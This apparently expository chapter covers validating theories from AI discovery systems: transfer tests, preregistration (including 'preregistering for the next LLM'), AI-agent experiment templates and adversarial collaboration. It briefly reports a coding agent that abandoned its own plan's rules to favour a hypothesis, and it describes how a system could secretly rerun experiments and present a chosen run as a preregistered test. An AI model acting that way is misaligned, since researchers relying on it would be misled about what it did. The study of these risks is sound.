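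The organisers converted each model's error into a number of people. A score of 20 means that it takes the average of about 20 people's choices to predict the next person's choice better than the model does.

| Submission | Rank among 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST features with machine learning | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best purely psychological model, based on BEAST | 2 | 22.7 |
| The only model with no psychological theory | 16 | 15.2 |

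The theory mattered much more here than the learning algorithm. The first two models did not differ significantly, and the winner's predictions correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's. Plonsky and colleagues see this similarity as an advantage, because BEAST's mechanisms can usually explain the hybrid's predictions.

The new problems came from the same space as the old ones, so the competition was closer to a held-out test than a transfer test. The 2025 version, which calls the hybrid BEAST-GB, provides the evidence that it generalises to new experimental contexts. A similar method has worked in finance. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* trained a neural network first on data simulated from an economic model and then on real data. This network predicted option prices much better than the economic model or a network trained on real data alone.

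Theory does not always help, though. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) covers gambles described in words instead of numbers. Language models trained directly on such choices did better than models that used BEAST, although hybrids still did better on gambles described in numbers. BEAST's assumptions about payoffs and probabilities may be less useful when people have to work these out from a story.

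### Why passing can mislead

The two sources may share the artifact, so the number of datasets matters less than whether any of them lacks the suspected flaw. If the colleague who repeated the memory experiment had used another website, the interference theory would have passed the test, and its supporters could have cited two independent datasets.

The training data of the language model that proposed the theory may also have included descriptions of the second dataset, or even the data themselves. To check whether such exposure affects results in economics, Dunn, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching to the Test*, had language models classify text from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. Some models did worse on text they could not have seen than on older text. Freezing the program does not solve this, because the model may have used what it learned in training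 to choose a mechanism that fits both datasets. Unpublished data, or data collected after the model's training ended, are safer.

Test data can influence a theory indirectly even without a language model. According to Thomas and colleagues, BEAST's developers had set its parameters using training data from CPC15. A network trained on BEAST's predictions and then on choices13k had therefore received some information about the laboratory choices. This may partly explain why it predicted them better than the network trained on choices13k alone.

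Developers can also report only the transfer tests that went well, so an examiner should ask for every dataset they tried.

Passing the test may be only weak evidence for a theory, because the test may have been easy. If accuracy hardly varied in the laboratory, a theory that predicted constant accuracy would also pass.

### Finding out why a theory failed

A bad score can come from a mistake in handling the data. The new dataset may record probabilities as percentages, or list the options in another order. Running a well-established model on both datasets helps, because if that model also fails on the new one, the data or the code may be at fault. The new data may also be noisier. If no model could have done much better on it, the normalised transfer error will be close to 1.

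If other models predict the new data well, the next step is to refit the theory and see which parameters change. If a small change in a parameter that describes the participants restores the fit, the mechanism may still be right. If the theory fits only with the mechanism removed, as with interference in the laboratory, the mechanism is probably wrong or at least incomplete. A theory that fits badly even with every parameter free has the wrong form for the new data.

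The examiner can then look for the cases with the largest errors and try to explain them, as Thomas and colleagues did with dominated gambles and decision noise. Because this explanation was chosen after seeing the data, it needs its own test. For the memory experiment, researchers could recruit new participants from the original website and randomly assign half of them to a supervised video call. If boredom caused the decline, accuracy should stay steady in the supervised group. If interference caused it, accuracy should decline equally in both groups.

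A theory can also fail outside its limits and still be right within them. Kepler's ellipses, for example, are right for planets with a single sun. Einsiedler argues that researchers should state a theory's *scope*, the set of situations it is meant to cover, before they evaluate it. In her framework, a theory gets no credit for situations outside its scope. A narrow scope therefore helps a theory avoid some failures, but the theory gets less credit than one that succeeds more widely.

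Limits that the developers add after a failure deserve more suspicion. The developers could save the interference theory by restricting it to unsupervised participants, but they would then need to explain why supervision affects memory traces and test that explanation with a new prediction. An examiner who only wants to forecast average scores in unsupervised online tests with the same fee and format could still use the equation.

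## Preregistering the theory's predictions

A report of a transfer test seldom proves when the researchers made their choices. A researcher who dropped bored participants because the fit improved could describe the study in the same words as one who had planned to drop them. Researchers can prove the timing through *preregistration*, which means filing their prediction and analysis plan with a registry such as OSF or AsPredicted before the data for the test exist. The registry dates the plan and keeps a copy that nobody can edit. Once the plan is public, readers can compare it with what the researchers did.

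### What the plan has to fix

The proposed experiment puts half the participants on a supervised video call to distinguish interference from boredom. Its plan could be loose or binding.

| | Loose plan | Binding plan |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The interference theory | One saved program, with its constants and a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Prediction | Accuracy will fall | Under supervision, accuracy will fall from 90% in the first quarter to 62% in the last |
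| Sample | About 400 people | 200 people per group, with no analysis until the last one has finished |
| Exclusions | Careless participants | Only people whose connection fails before the end |
| Test | Compare the quarters | The average fall in the supervised group, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Result that counts against the theory | None | An interval entirely below 14 points, half the predicted fall |

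A fall of one point would still be consistent with the loose prediction. The binding plan should also state that the result is inconclusive if the interval extends both above and below 14 points.

The rules for excluding participants deserve as much care as the prediction. By the last quarter, three-quarters of the unsupervised participants are pressing keys at random. Accuracy is 60% if the researchers keep everyone and 90% if they exclude everyone who has given up. If they chose the rule after seeing the data, they could get almost any result in between.

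How successful a prediction appears also depends on the measure used. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many, but a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

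Hofman and colleagues therefore propose that researchers preregister twice. Before training any model, researchers register the question, the outcome, the data, the measure and the simple models they will compare against. After choosing a final model, but before opening the test data, they register that model and any changes to the first plan. Six doctoral students tried the form on a practice problem. Three of them said they would respond to a disappointing test score with steps that involved going back to the test data, so not all of them had learned the form's purpose from using it.

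A theory in the form of a program is easy to freeze. The 2026 study *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*, which tested three AI models of gene activity, shows how far researchers can take this. The researchers locked the design, checked that the code gave the same output every time, and ran the final test once. They also recorded fingerprints of the labels and the split into training and test data, which would reveal a later change to either. For two of the three models, they claim only that they followed the protocol they had already locked, not that they preregistered separately.

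### Who should file it

Private trial runs are expensive for human researchers who study people, but not for agents. An agent in the study by Miao and colleagues spent about 15 minutes and $1.68 on its 100 models. A thousand such searches would cost less than $1,700.

If all those trials use old data, they don't undermine a later test on new data. But a system that can also produce the test data, by questioning simulated participants or recruiting real ones, could run an experiment many times, then file a plan for a version that worked and present that already finished run as the test.

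A plan that stays in an agent's own files does not prevent the agent from choosing results to fit its hypothesis. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared the plans two coding agents wrote with the conclusions they reached. Under ordinary instructions, one agent quoted a rule from its own plan in 10 of 20 conclusions. When told to pick whichever defensible result best fitted the hypothesis, it quoted one in only 2 of 20, and its plans became less explicit. The other agent never relaxed its significance threshold in response to that instruction, but a reader can't tell in advance which kind of agent wrote a plan.

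*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems register every hypothesis in a central, machine-readable repository before they start any simulation or automated laboratory test. The software could do this with one automatic request, so skipping it would have to be deliberate. The repository would also preserve failed ideas, which journals rarely publish.

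Automatic filing helps only if readers can see all the filings. If a system registers 1,000 false predictions and tests each at the 5% level, about 50 will pass by chance. Each of those 50 will have a properly dated plan, and a reader who sees only one of these results will be misled. The system can draft the plan, but someone outside the development team should file it, collect the new data, and report how many other plans the system has registered.

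### Preregistering for the next language model

If the data were already available, the date on a preregistered plan is weak evidence that the plan was written before the results were known. CPC15, the laboratory dataset on risky choice, has been public for years, so anyone could run a test on it before preregistering that test.

Language models create the same problem when researchers use them as measuring instruments, because researchers can get a model's answers at any time, much like data that already exist. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a programme helps people eat less, and uses a language model to judge from participants' food diaries whether they ate less. If the first prompt shows no effect, the researcher can reword it or change the model's settings until some version does.

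In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop their procedure on current models, preregister it with rules for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. (This is a different Thomas from the one who compared choices13k with CPC15.) The rules have to be clear enough for an outsider to apply. They might name the model families and set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a limit on unusable answers.

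To test how well this works, the three researchers needed tasks where they knew there was no effect. In the first, a model labels 100 scientific peer reviews as human-written or AI-generated. All date from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI-generated reviews is presumably zero. In the second, a model compares 100 pairs of food diaries, each from one person on consecutive days, and picks the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and in the full set of 9,161 pairs, the second day had fewer calories half the time.

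They tried 11 configurations, each a combination of prompt and settings. Six differed in wording. The plainest just asked for a label. The other five asked the model to consider evidence for the desired answer, gave it detailed criteria, hinted at the answer, included worked examples, or called the research promising and added rules for unclear cases. Two more configurations kept the plain wording but changed how randomly the model chose its words. The last three put ten items into one prompt.

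A configuration counted as a *hack* if it moved the result at least three percentage points in the desired direction. That meant labelling at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picking the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The main outcome was the *mitigation rate*, the share of hacks that failed on the next model:

mitigation rate = #{(*m*, *c*): H(*m*, *c*) = 1 and H(next(*m*, *c*), *c*) = 0} / #{(*m*, *c*): H(*m*, *c*) = 1 and next(*m*, *c*) exists}

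Here H(*m*, *c*) is 1 if configuration *c* is a hack on model *m* and 0 otherwise, next(*m*, *c*) is the next released model that gives usable answers with *c*, and # means "the number of". For example, one configuration made GPT-5.4 pick the second day in 55% of the pairs. The next model, Grok 4.20, picked it in 50%, so that hack didn't carry over.

The study covered 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Fourteen were already out when the researchers preregistered their own study on 25 March 2026, and six came later. Grok 4.20, the first of the six, appeared on 31 March and provided the preregistered test.

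| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks, all models | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |
| Hacks on GPT-5.4, just before the preregistration | 1 | 6 |
| Failed on Grok 4.20, just after it | 1 | 5 |

In the preregistered run, 6 of 7 hacks failed. The researchers had not listed GPT-5.4 among their pilot models because it came out shortly before they filed. Starting from the previous model, GPT-5.3 Chat, leads to the same conclusion, because all five of its hacks failed on Grok 4.20.

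### Lucky scores and lasting hacks

The mitigation rate depends on how easily a configuration counts as a hack. With 100 pairs of diaries, a model choosing at random would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. The researchers deliberately set the threshold low to detect small shifts. A conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, and only two of the 44 diary hacks reached that.

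Many of the diary hacks were therefore probably lucky scores that did not repeat. The published results support this. Of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration, 24% were hacks. After a hack, the same configuration was a hack on the next model 27% of the time, so an earlier success barely helped predict the next one. For the peer reviews, only 12% of the 197 usable combinations were hacks, but the figure rose to 26% after a hack. Putting ten reviews into one plain prompt worked as a hack on three models in a row, which looks more like a shared weakness than luck.

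Preregistration protects well against luck but less well against a shared weakness. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah also considered a researcher who preregisters the configuration with the strongest effect on the current model, or the one that has worked most often so far. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or more overall and at least 50% for each company's models separately, though some of the per-company comparisons involved very few hacks.

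Researchers who wait for a newer model would still need to commit to a procedure. Four of the six later models had at least one hack among the 11 configurations, and a researcher free to keep searching could try many more.

A safeguard that hid real effects would also get a high mitigation rate, so the researchers checked for this with the diaries. They resampled the pairs to create datasets in which the second day was lower in 55%, 60% and so on up to 95% of cases. Then they measured how often an effect found with one model was also found with the next, and compared this with how often it was found again with the same model and a new sample. The confidence intervals overlapped at every effect strength, so switching models caused no detectable loss. This test also used the low 53% threshold, and a stricter one might reveal a difference.

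Someone who filed predictions on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next eligible model.

Both tasks asked for one of two labels on 100 items, so other kinds of analysis may give different rates. Testing a theory about people with a new model also can't rule out errors that language models share. If language models in general treat online participants' boredom as forgetting, the next one probably will too. A result that carries over to the next model doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but it could still be wrong about people.

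### A template for experiments with AI agents

Some researchers experiment on AI agents to learn how they negotiate or whether they share human biases. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much the result of such an experiment can depend on its design. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. The versions combined nine language models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring in three models from different companies and left out the versions that showed the opposite.

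Vaccaro's template asks researchers to commit to the following before they collect data.

| Field | What the researcher enters |
|---|---|
| Models and settings | Exact versions, access dates, randomness settings, and limits on output length, time and retries |
| Prompts | The full text, including examples, and the source of any documents the agent can look up |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and models the researcher tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis |
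| Status of each analysis | Whether it tests a hypothesis or looks for one |
| Outcome and test | The main measure, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it |
| AI judges | The judge's version and prompt, and what happens if judges disagree or refuse |
| Exclusions | How to treat refusals and unreadable answers |
| Robustness checks | Every variant the researcher will run, with a promise to report them all |
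| Later stages | Rules for changing the design after a pilot, such as using harder items if accuracy exceeds 90% |
| Sharing | Where others will find the raw outputs, data and code |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun |

The pilot history is especially useful for a discovery system because it puts the number of private trials in the same document as the prediction. But the form depends on honesty, since a researcher who has already run the experiment on an existing model can still sign the attestation. Vaccaro replies that a signed record makes lying riskier. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah's rule protects better against this kind of cheating, because nobody can have tested an unreleased model. Researchers can easily combine the two by using Vaccaro's form to specify everything about the experiment except the model version, which they replace with a rule for choosing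 a future model.

A dishonest researcher could also file many plans in private and publish only the one that worked. If each hack independently has a 27% chance of surviving on the next model, the chance that at least one of five survives is about 80%. According to Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes every plan public after an embargo. Neither measure would stop someone who filed different-looking plans from several accounts.

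### The cost to open-ended search

Discovery systems are useful partly because they try things that nobody planned. Gunsilius and colleagues note that specifying an agent's whole analysis in advance would prevent biased selection but also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites a survey in which researchers associated preregistration with longer projects and more stress, although they recommended it overall.

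Most of this objection disappears if the plan covers only the final test. Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025) describe one version of this approach, the *registered model*, in *External validation of machine learning models*. Researchers search freely, then freeze the finished model, deposit it publicly with all the data preparation steps, and only then collect the test data. A system could try 10,000 theories before the deposit without weakening the test. Researchers can report any surprising finding in the new data as exploratory and preregister a follow-up.

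The remaining drawback is that participants reserved for the test can't be used in the search. Gallitto and colleagues suggest deciding the split as the data come in. After every ten participants or so, the researchers estimate how much the model would gain from more data and whether enough participants would be left for a conclusive test. Once a stopping rule they fixed beforehand is met, they freeze the model and test it on the remaining participants. They can start the test early if the model has stopped improving, but a weak model needs a larger test because its effect is harder to detect.

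Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more than expensive ones do, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. This is a reply to others who have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro's argument seems right, and the anchoring example illustrates it well.

### Vague plans

Preregistration has a mixed record among human researchers. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals and found no evidence that preregistration alone reduced p-hacking. Many preregistrations did too little to constrain the analysis. There were signs of less p-hacking and publication bias where researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan.

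Readers may not agree on what a plan predicts. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020), pairs of coders counted the hypotheses in 106 plans and got the same number for only 14% of them. A form with 26 specific questions and an outside check for completeness restricted researchers' choices better than a looser form, but it still left some open.

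Fixing one part of the plan may not be enough for AI agents either. Miao and colleagues repeated their experiment on agents with opposing beliefs, but fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate. The gap between the two groups was about as large as before, because the agents' other choices about the analysis were enough to produce opposing conclusions.

The best way to preregister a theory's predictions is to register code. A program makes one prediction for each input, so readers don't have to guess what the theory implies, and the analysis script can apply the exclusions and check whether the predictions held. Before filing, researchers can run the script on made-up data to find decisions they forgot to make, such as how to handle a participant who skips half the words.

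Outside review also helps. In a *Registered Report*, a journal's reviewers assess the plan before data collection, and the journal agrees to publish the results, whatever they are, if the researchers follow the plan. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues cite a comparison in which 44% of Registered Reports had positive results, against 96% of ordinary articles. Part of that difference could be because researchers choose this format for riskier hypotheses. Pick and colleagues find the evidence for ordinary preregistration much weaker. Researchers often depart from their plans without disclosing it, so someone has to compare the paper with the plan.

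### Confirming an artifact

Even a perfect plan can confirm a wrong theory. Suppose the interference theory's developers freeze their program, register a predicted accuracy of 62% for the last quarter, and recruit 400 new people from the same website for the same fee. The new people get bored at the same rate as the first group, accuracy falls to 60%, and the prediction succeeds. The developers have ruled out luck and post-hoc selection, but boredom caused the drop in accuracy both times.

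The choices13k replication on a second recruitment website had the same weakness. Preregistering it would have protected better against selective reporting, but would not have revealed guessing common to both groups of online participants.

Preregistration can expose a badly chosen test before anyone knows the result, though it can't fix the test. A plan should therefore state the most plausible rival explanation and what that explanation predicts. In the video-call experiment, interference predicts a fall of 28 points under supervision, while boredom predicts almost none. In the repeat on the same website, both predict the same fall. A reviewer who saw these predictions would know before the repeat began that it could not distinguish between the two explanations.

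## Adversarial collaboration with and between AI systems

Developers who write a rival explanation's prediction into their own plan may get the prediction wrong. In the plan for the video-call experiment, the boredom theory predicts almost no fall in accuracy under supervision. Someone who believes that theory might object that people can drift off during a silent video call, so a fall would not count against it. That objection looks like an excuse once the results are in, but if it is raised earlier, the researchers can add a check, such as an occasional instruction to press a particular key.

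In an *adversarial collaboration*, supporters of rival theories design a test together, so they have to raise their objections to it early. They state their theories precisely, look for a situation where the predictions differ, and agree on what each result would mean. Then they collect the evidence, often with a neutral party in charge, and publish it jointly whichever side it favours. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman took up the method out of frustration with debates where each side cited only the evidence that suited it. The method slightly predates his work on it. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, trace the first explicit case to 1988, when two teams whose experiments on the same question had disagreed designed new ones together.

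### The COGITATE project

The largest adversarial collaboration so far, COGITATE, tests theories of consciousness. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports its first experiment. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly amplifies the information and broadcasts it widely. *Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find the right kind of network mainly at the back of the brain.

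Supporters of both theories agreed on and preregistered the predictions and the pass marks. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded brain activity with scanners or, in 34 patients, with electrodes inside the skull. They used a third of the data to settle the analysis and the rest for the final test.

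| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of the experience? | Mainly at the back, and the front adds nothing | At the front too | Both areas showed whether the image was a face or an object, but the front mostly did not show which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image stays on? | Steady activity at the back | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it vanishes | Steady activity at the back for the type of image but not for its orientation; at the front, a burst only when it appeared |
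| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the back, for as long as the image lasts | The back with the front, briefly | The preregistered measure supported neither theory |

The missing second burst was the worst result for the workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal regions showed the predicted pair of bursts, although electrodes in visual areas picked up responses to the image vanishing. The worst result for integrated information theory was the missing synchronisation, but the evidence for this failure is weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the theory predicted synchronisation, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

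Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. The neutral team and the two camps each wrote a separate part of the discussion. A later reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, points out that the experiment confirmed several of the workspace theory's predictions, including the burst when an image appears. It adds that the participants could see every image clearly, so the experiment could not test the theory's central claims, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

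The first point is correct. The second is fair, but it does not remove the failure. If the workspace broadcasts whatever a person is conscious of, it should broadcast an image in plain view. Ferrante and colleagues chose clear images so that nobody could blame a failure on a weak signal. The theory's supporters had also agreed to the prediction of a second burst before anyone saw the data.

A theory's proponents can still give up the prediction and keep the theory. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* describes all three predictions as new but fairly peripheral, because they concern the location and timing of brain activity rather than the core of either theory. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, add that other theories share some of the predictions, so an experiment can count against several theories without distinguishing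 between them. Giving up a prediction is harder with a theory that a discovery system has written as a program, because its predictions follow from the code.

Adversarial collaboration is slow. Cogitate's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes a seven-year effort. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since laid out further tests in monkeys and mice.

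Adversarial collaboration also rarely changes anyone's mind. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 such projects. Few had abandoned their theory. One said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." Another said that their own team's sharp disagreement with an existing model was partly due to an analytical decision the team had made. Most had found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, mainly because the two sides argued at length about methods, but serious conflicts were rare and most rated the result highly. These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had given up on a collaboration replied. For someone deciding whether to rely on a theory, the useful result is a list of predictions that failed by a standard the theory's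 supporters had accepted.

### AI as an assistant to human rivals

Much of the effort in an adversarial collaboration goes into working out what the disagreement is. Language models can help with this, as they did in a dispute about why people overestimate the size of minorities. *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues, 2022) reported 12 experiments with 942 participants. It proposed that members of minorities stand out because they are uncommon, which makes them seem more numerous than they are. In one experiment, white Americans saw displays in which either the Black faces or the white faces were in the minority. They overestimated the minority more when it was Black, which Kardosh and colleagues attributed to the participants' knowledge of American society.

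Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues, in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, suspected that the original result arose because darker faces stood out more against the white background. They repeated the experiment with 199 people, showing the faces on white and on black backgrounds, and found that the effect depended on the background. With another 195 people, they got the same pattern from light and dark grey discs, which belong to no social group. Kardosh and Sklar, of the original team, still cited the difference between Black and white minorities as evidence for their theory in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, published in February 2026, this time against another rival explanation.

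Members of both camps also joined a collaboration led by Barbara Mellers. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how language models extracted and organised each side's claims and drafted experiments to test the points of disagreement. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces in the display and the participants' own communities.

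This design separates the two explanations. A dark face on a white background stands out equally for everyone, so if brightness alone caused the errors, they would be the same in every community. If social knowledge matters, the errors should depend on who is in the minority where the participant lives. Participants overestimated minorities in general, and did so more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer together in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

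The result supports a social effect, though brightness may still have contributed to the original finding. It is weaker evidence about the value of the AI, since Mellers and colleagues did not compare their procedure with an unaided collaboration. But the procedure is a fairly safe way to use a language model, because if the model misstates a theory, the people who hold that theory will notice and have good reason to object.

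Some evidence supports keeping people in charge of such work. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, 2026) compared teams that checked whether published social-science results could be reproduced. Teams led by AI did worse than people with AI assistance, who did no better than people working alone. Newer models may have changed that ranking.

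### AI agents as the rivals

A discovery system can produce a theory in an afternoon, but few human rivals will spend years testing it. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) therefore gives the rival theories to AI agents.

Each agent represents one theory, which a language model has implemented as one or more programs. At the start of a cycle, the system calculates where the programs' predictions differ most. The agents use this to propose experiments that would distinguish their own theory from the others, and the system discards malformed proposals and runs the most informative one. It then updates the probability of each theory. The agents interpret the result, criticise one another's theories and may revise their own parameters and secondary assumptions before the next cycle.

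The system picks the experiment with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the amount of uncertainty about the theories that the experiment should remove on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

H = −Σ P(theory) × log₂ P(theory)

Entropy is 1 bit when two theories are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. For an experiment *d* with possible outcomes *y*,

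expected gain = H before − Σ P(*y* | *d*) × H after *y*

Suppose the interference and boredom theories start out equally likely. The table gives invented probabilities for three experiments.

| Experiment and outcome | Probability if interference is right | Probability if boredom is right | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat on the same website: accuracy falls by at least 14 points | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
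| Five-minute break halfway: accuracy recovers | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Supervised video call: accuracy falls by at least 14 points | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

In the last row, a large fall would raise the probability of interference from 50% to 90%. Without one, it would drop to 10%. Either way, the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits.

The calculation covers only theories that somebody has entered. If the agents represented only interference and another theory of memory that also predicts a decline under supervision, the video call would look nearly useless. The system would not choose it, even though it could have revealed boredom as an explanation.

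Chandramouli and colleagues ran a recovery test with three classic theories of how people learn categories. Suppose someone is learning which mushrooms are poisonous. According to the Generalized Context Model (GCM), they compare each new mushroom with all the ones they remember. According to RULEX, they adopt a simple rule, such as "red ones are poisonous", and memorise the exceptions. According to SUSTAIN, they group similar mushrooms together and start a new group when one surprises them. The researchers used each theory in turn to simulate participants' answers, and replaced between 0 and 40% of the answers with random ones.

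Without noise, the system always identified the right theory. With noise, it still identified GCM at every level, and it usually identified SUSTAIN except at the highest level. But once more than 10% of the answers were random, it no longer identified RULEX and favored a wrong theory instead. That much noise is not extreme for online data. In the noise model that Thomas and colleagues fitted to choices13k, about 28% of participants were guessing, though this is only a rough estimate of how many actually did.

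Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that their program-writing tool, which ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4, tends to write models in the style of GCM and SUSTAIN. If so, the competition was unfair before the agents started to argue. Results from this system that count against a rule-based theory on noisy data should carry little weight. The test also used only simulated participants, whereas AutoCog, which also tests rival theories against each other, recruits real ones.

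### Agents that try to break a claim

An agent can also attack a theory without defending a rival. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that this should be routine because agents have made favourable analyses so easy to produce. They gave two agents the same American health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other had to find no correlation. Both agents had to use defensible methods, and each reached its assigned result.

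The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the agents used different units. For every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre, the first agent estimated a depression score 0.045 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.068 points lower. Converted to the same units, the second agent's estimate was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher. The second agent's method was less precise, and its interval includes the first agent's estimate, so its result doesn't rule out a tiny association. But a reader who saw only "significant" in one report and "no evidence of an association" in the other would think they had reached opposite conclusions.

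Fa and Culjak propose a *falsification-first standard*, under which any claim that an agent helped to produce without an experiment should come with the best available attempt to refute it. The agent should propose other explanations and run checks that the claim would probably fail if it came from confounding, selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice of analysis. Journals could require a runnable copy of the analysis and encourage reviewers to test it with their own agents. Researchers could once excuse skipping such checks because they take time, but an agent that can produce an analysis with little effort can also try to refute it. Fa and Culjak would treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment has confirmed it.

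A critic could use response times to test the interference theory. People who have given up often answer faster than anyone can read, so the critic could exclude everyone who started doing that and see whether accuracy still falls among the rest.

Their example of a working application is POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues presented in 2025. Its agents derive consequences from a hypothesis and test them one after another on existing data. The system converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. One standard conversion is

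*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

Under this formula, p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.64 become 5, 2.5 and 0.625. The first two multiply to 12.5, and the third lowers the product to 7.8, so unfavorable results count too. If the hypothesis is false, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a system can keep testing and stop at 20 without raising its false positive rate above 5%. According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates and took a fraction of the time.

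The 5% guarantee depends on conditions that are easy to break. The agent must not choose a test because it has already seen that the data favour the hypothesis. The consequence it tests must also be false whenever the hypothesis is false. "Accuracy falls over the session" follows from the interference theory, but it also follows from boredom, so testing it repeatedly would push the product past 20 even if the theory were false. Fa and Culjak describe a similar mistake by POPPER, which can treat a statistical link between a genetic variant and a gene's activity in one type of blood cell as evidence of regulation where there is none. POPPER also works only with existing databases. Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments that distinguish between explanations, and expect access to automated laboratories to make that possible.

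### When the disagreement is staged

If one language model plays both sides, both may miss the explanation that matters. For example, the agents can argue at length about interference and some other memory process without either mentioning boredom as an explanation.

The agents' blind spots do less damage where data decide the outcome. In the loop that Chandramouli and colleagues built, a theory's probability depends on how well the program representing it predicted the results, so an agent cannot win by arguing well. The blind spots still affect the choice of theories, the programs that represent them and the experiments the agents think of. Where another language model judges the debate, they can also affect the verdict.

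The value of a second critic depends on how often it misses the same flaws as the first. If two critics each miss 30% of flaws independently, they both miss 9%. With a correlation of *r* between their misses, the share that both miss is

0.09 + 0.21 × *r*

At a correlation of 0.8, both critics miss about 26% of the flaws, so adding the second achieves very little. Developers can measure this overlap by planting flaws in sound work and counting how often the critics miss the same ones.

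Using models from different companies may not help much. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (September 2026), Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues asked 25 language models and 73 researchers to explain the same patterns in data. They converted the explanations into numerical representations of meaning and looked for clusters. Depending on the task, 92 to 100% of the models' explanations fell into a single dense cluster, compared with 10 to 32% of the human ones. Some of this could be a similarity of style, since the models all wrote at greater length than the people did. But the humans' numerical predictions were also more diverse than the models', by 86% on average.

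Having agents criticise one another does not reliably catch errors. In the experiment Maier describes, 936 AI scientists reviewed one another's work, but agents from the same model family still shared blind spots. Developers could at least make one agent responsible for finding flaws and require a recorded answer to each of its objections.

People don't always listen to an assigned devil's advocate either. *Who Does What?* cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played this role in a group of people. When its main task was to challenge the majority, the model had little effect on how well the group used advice from an AI.

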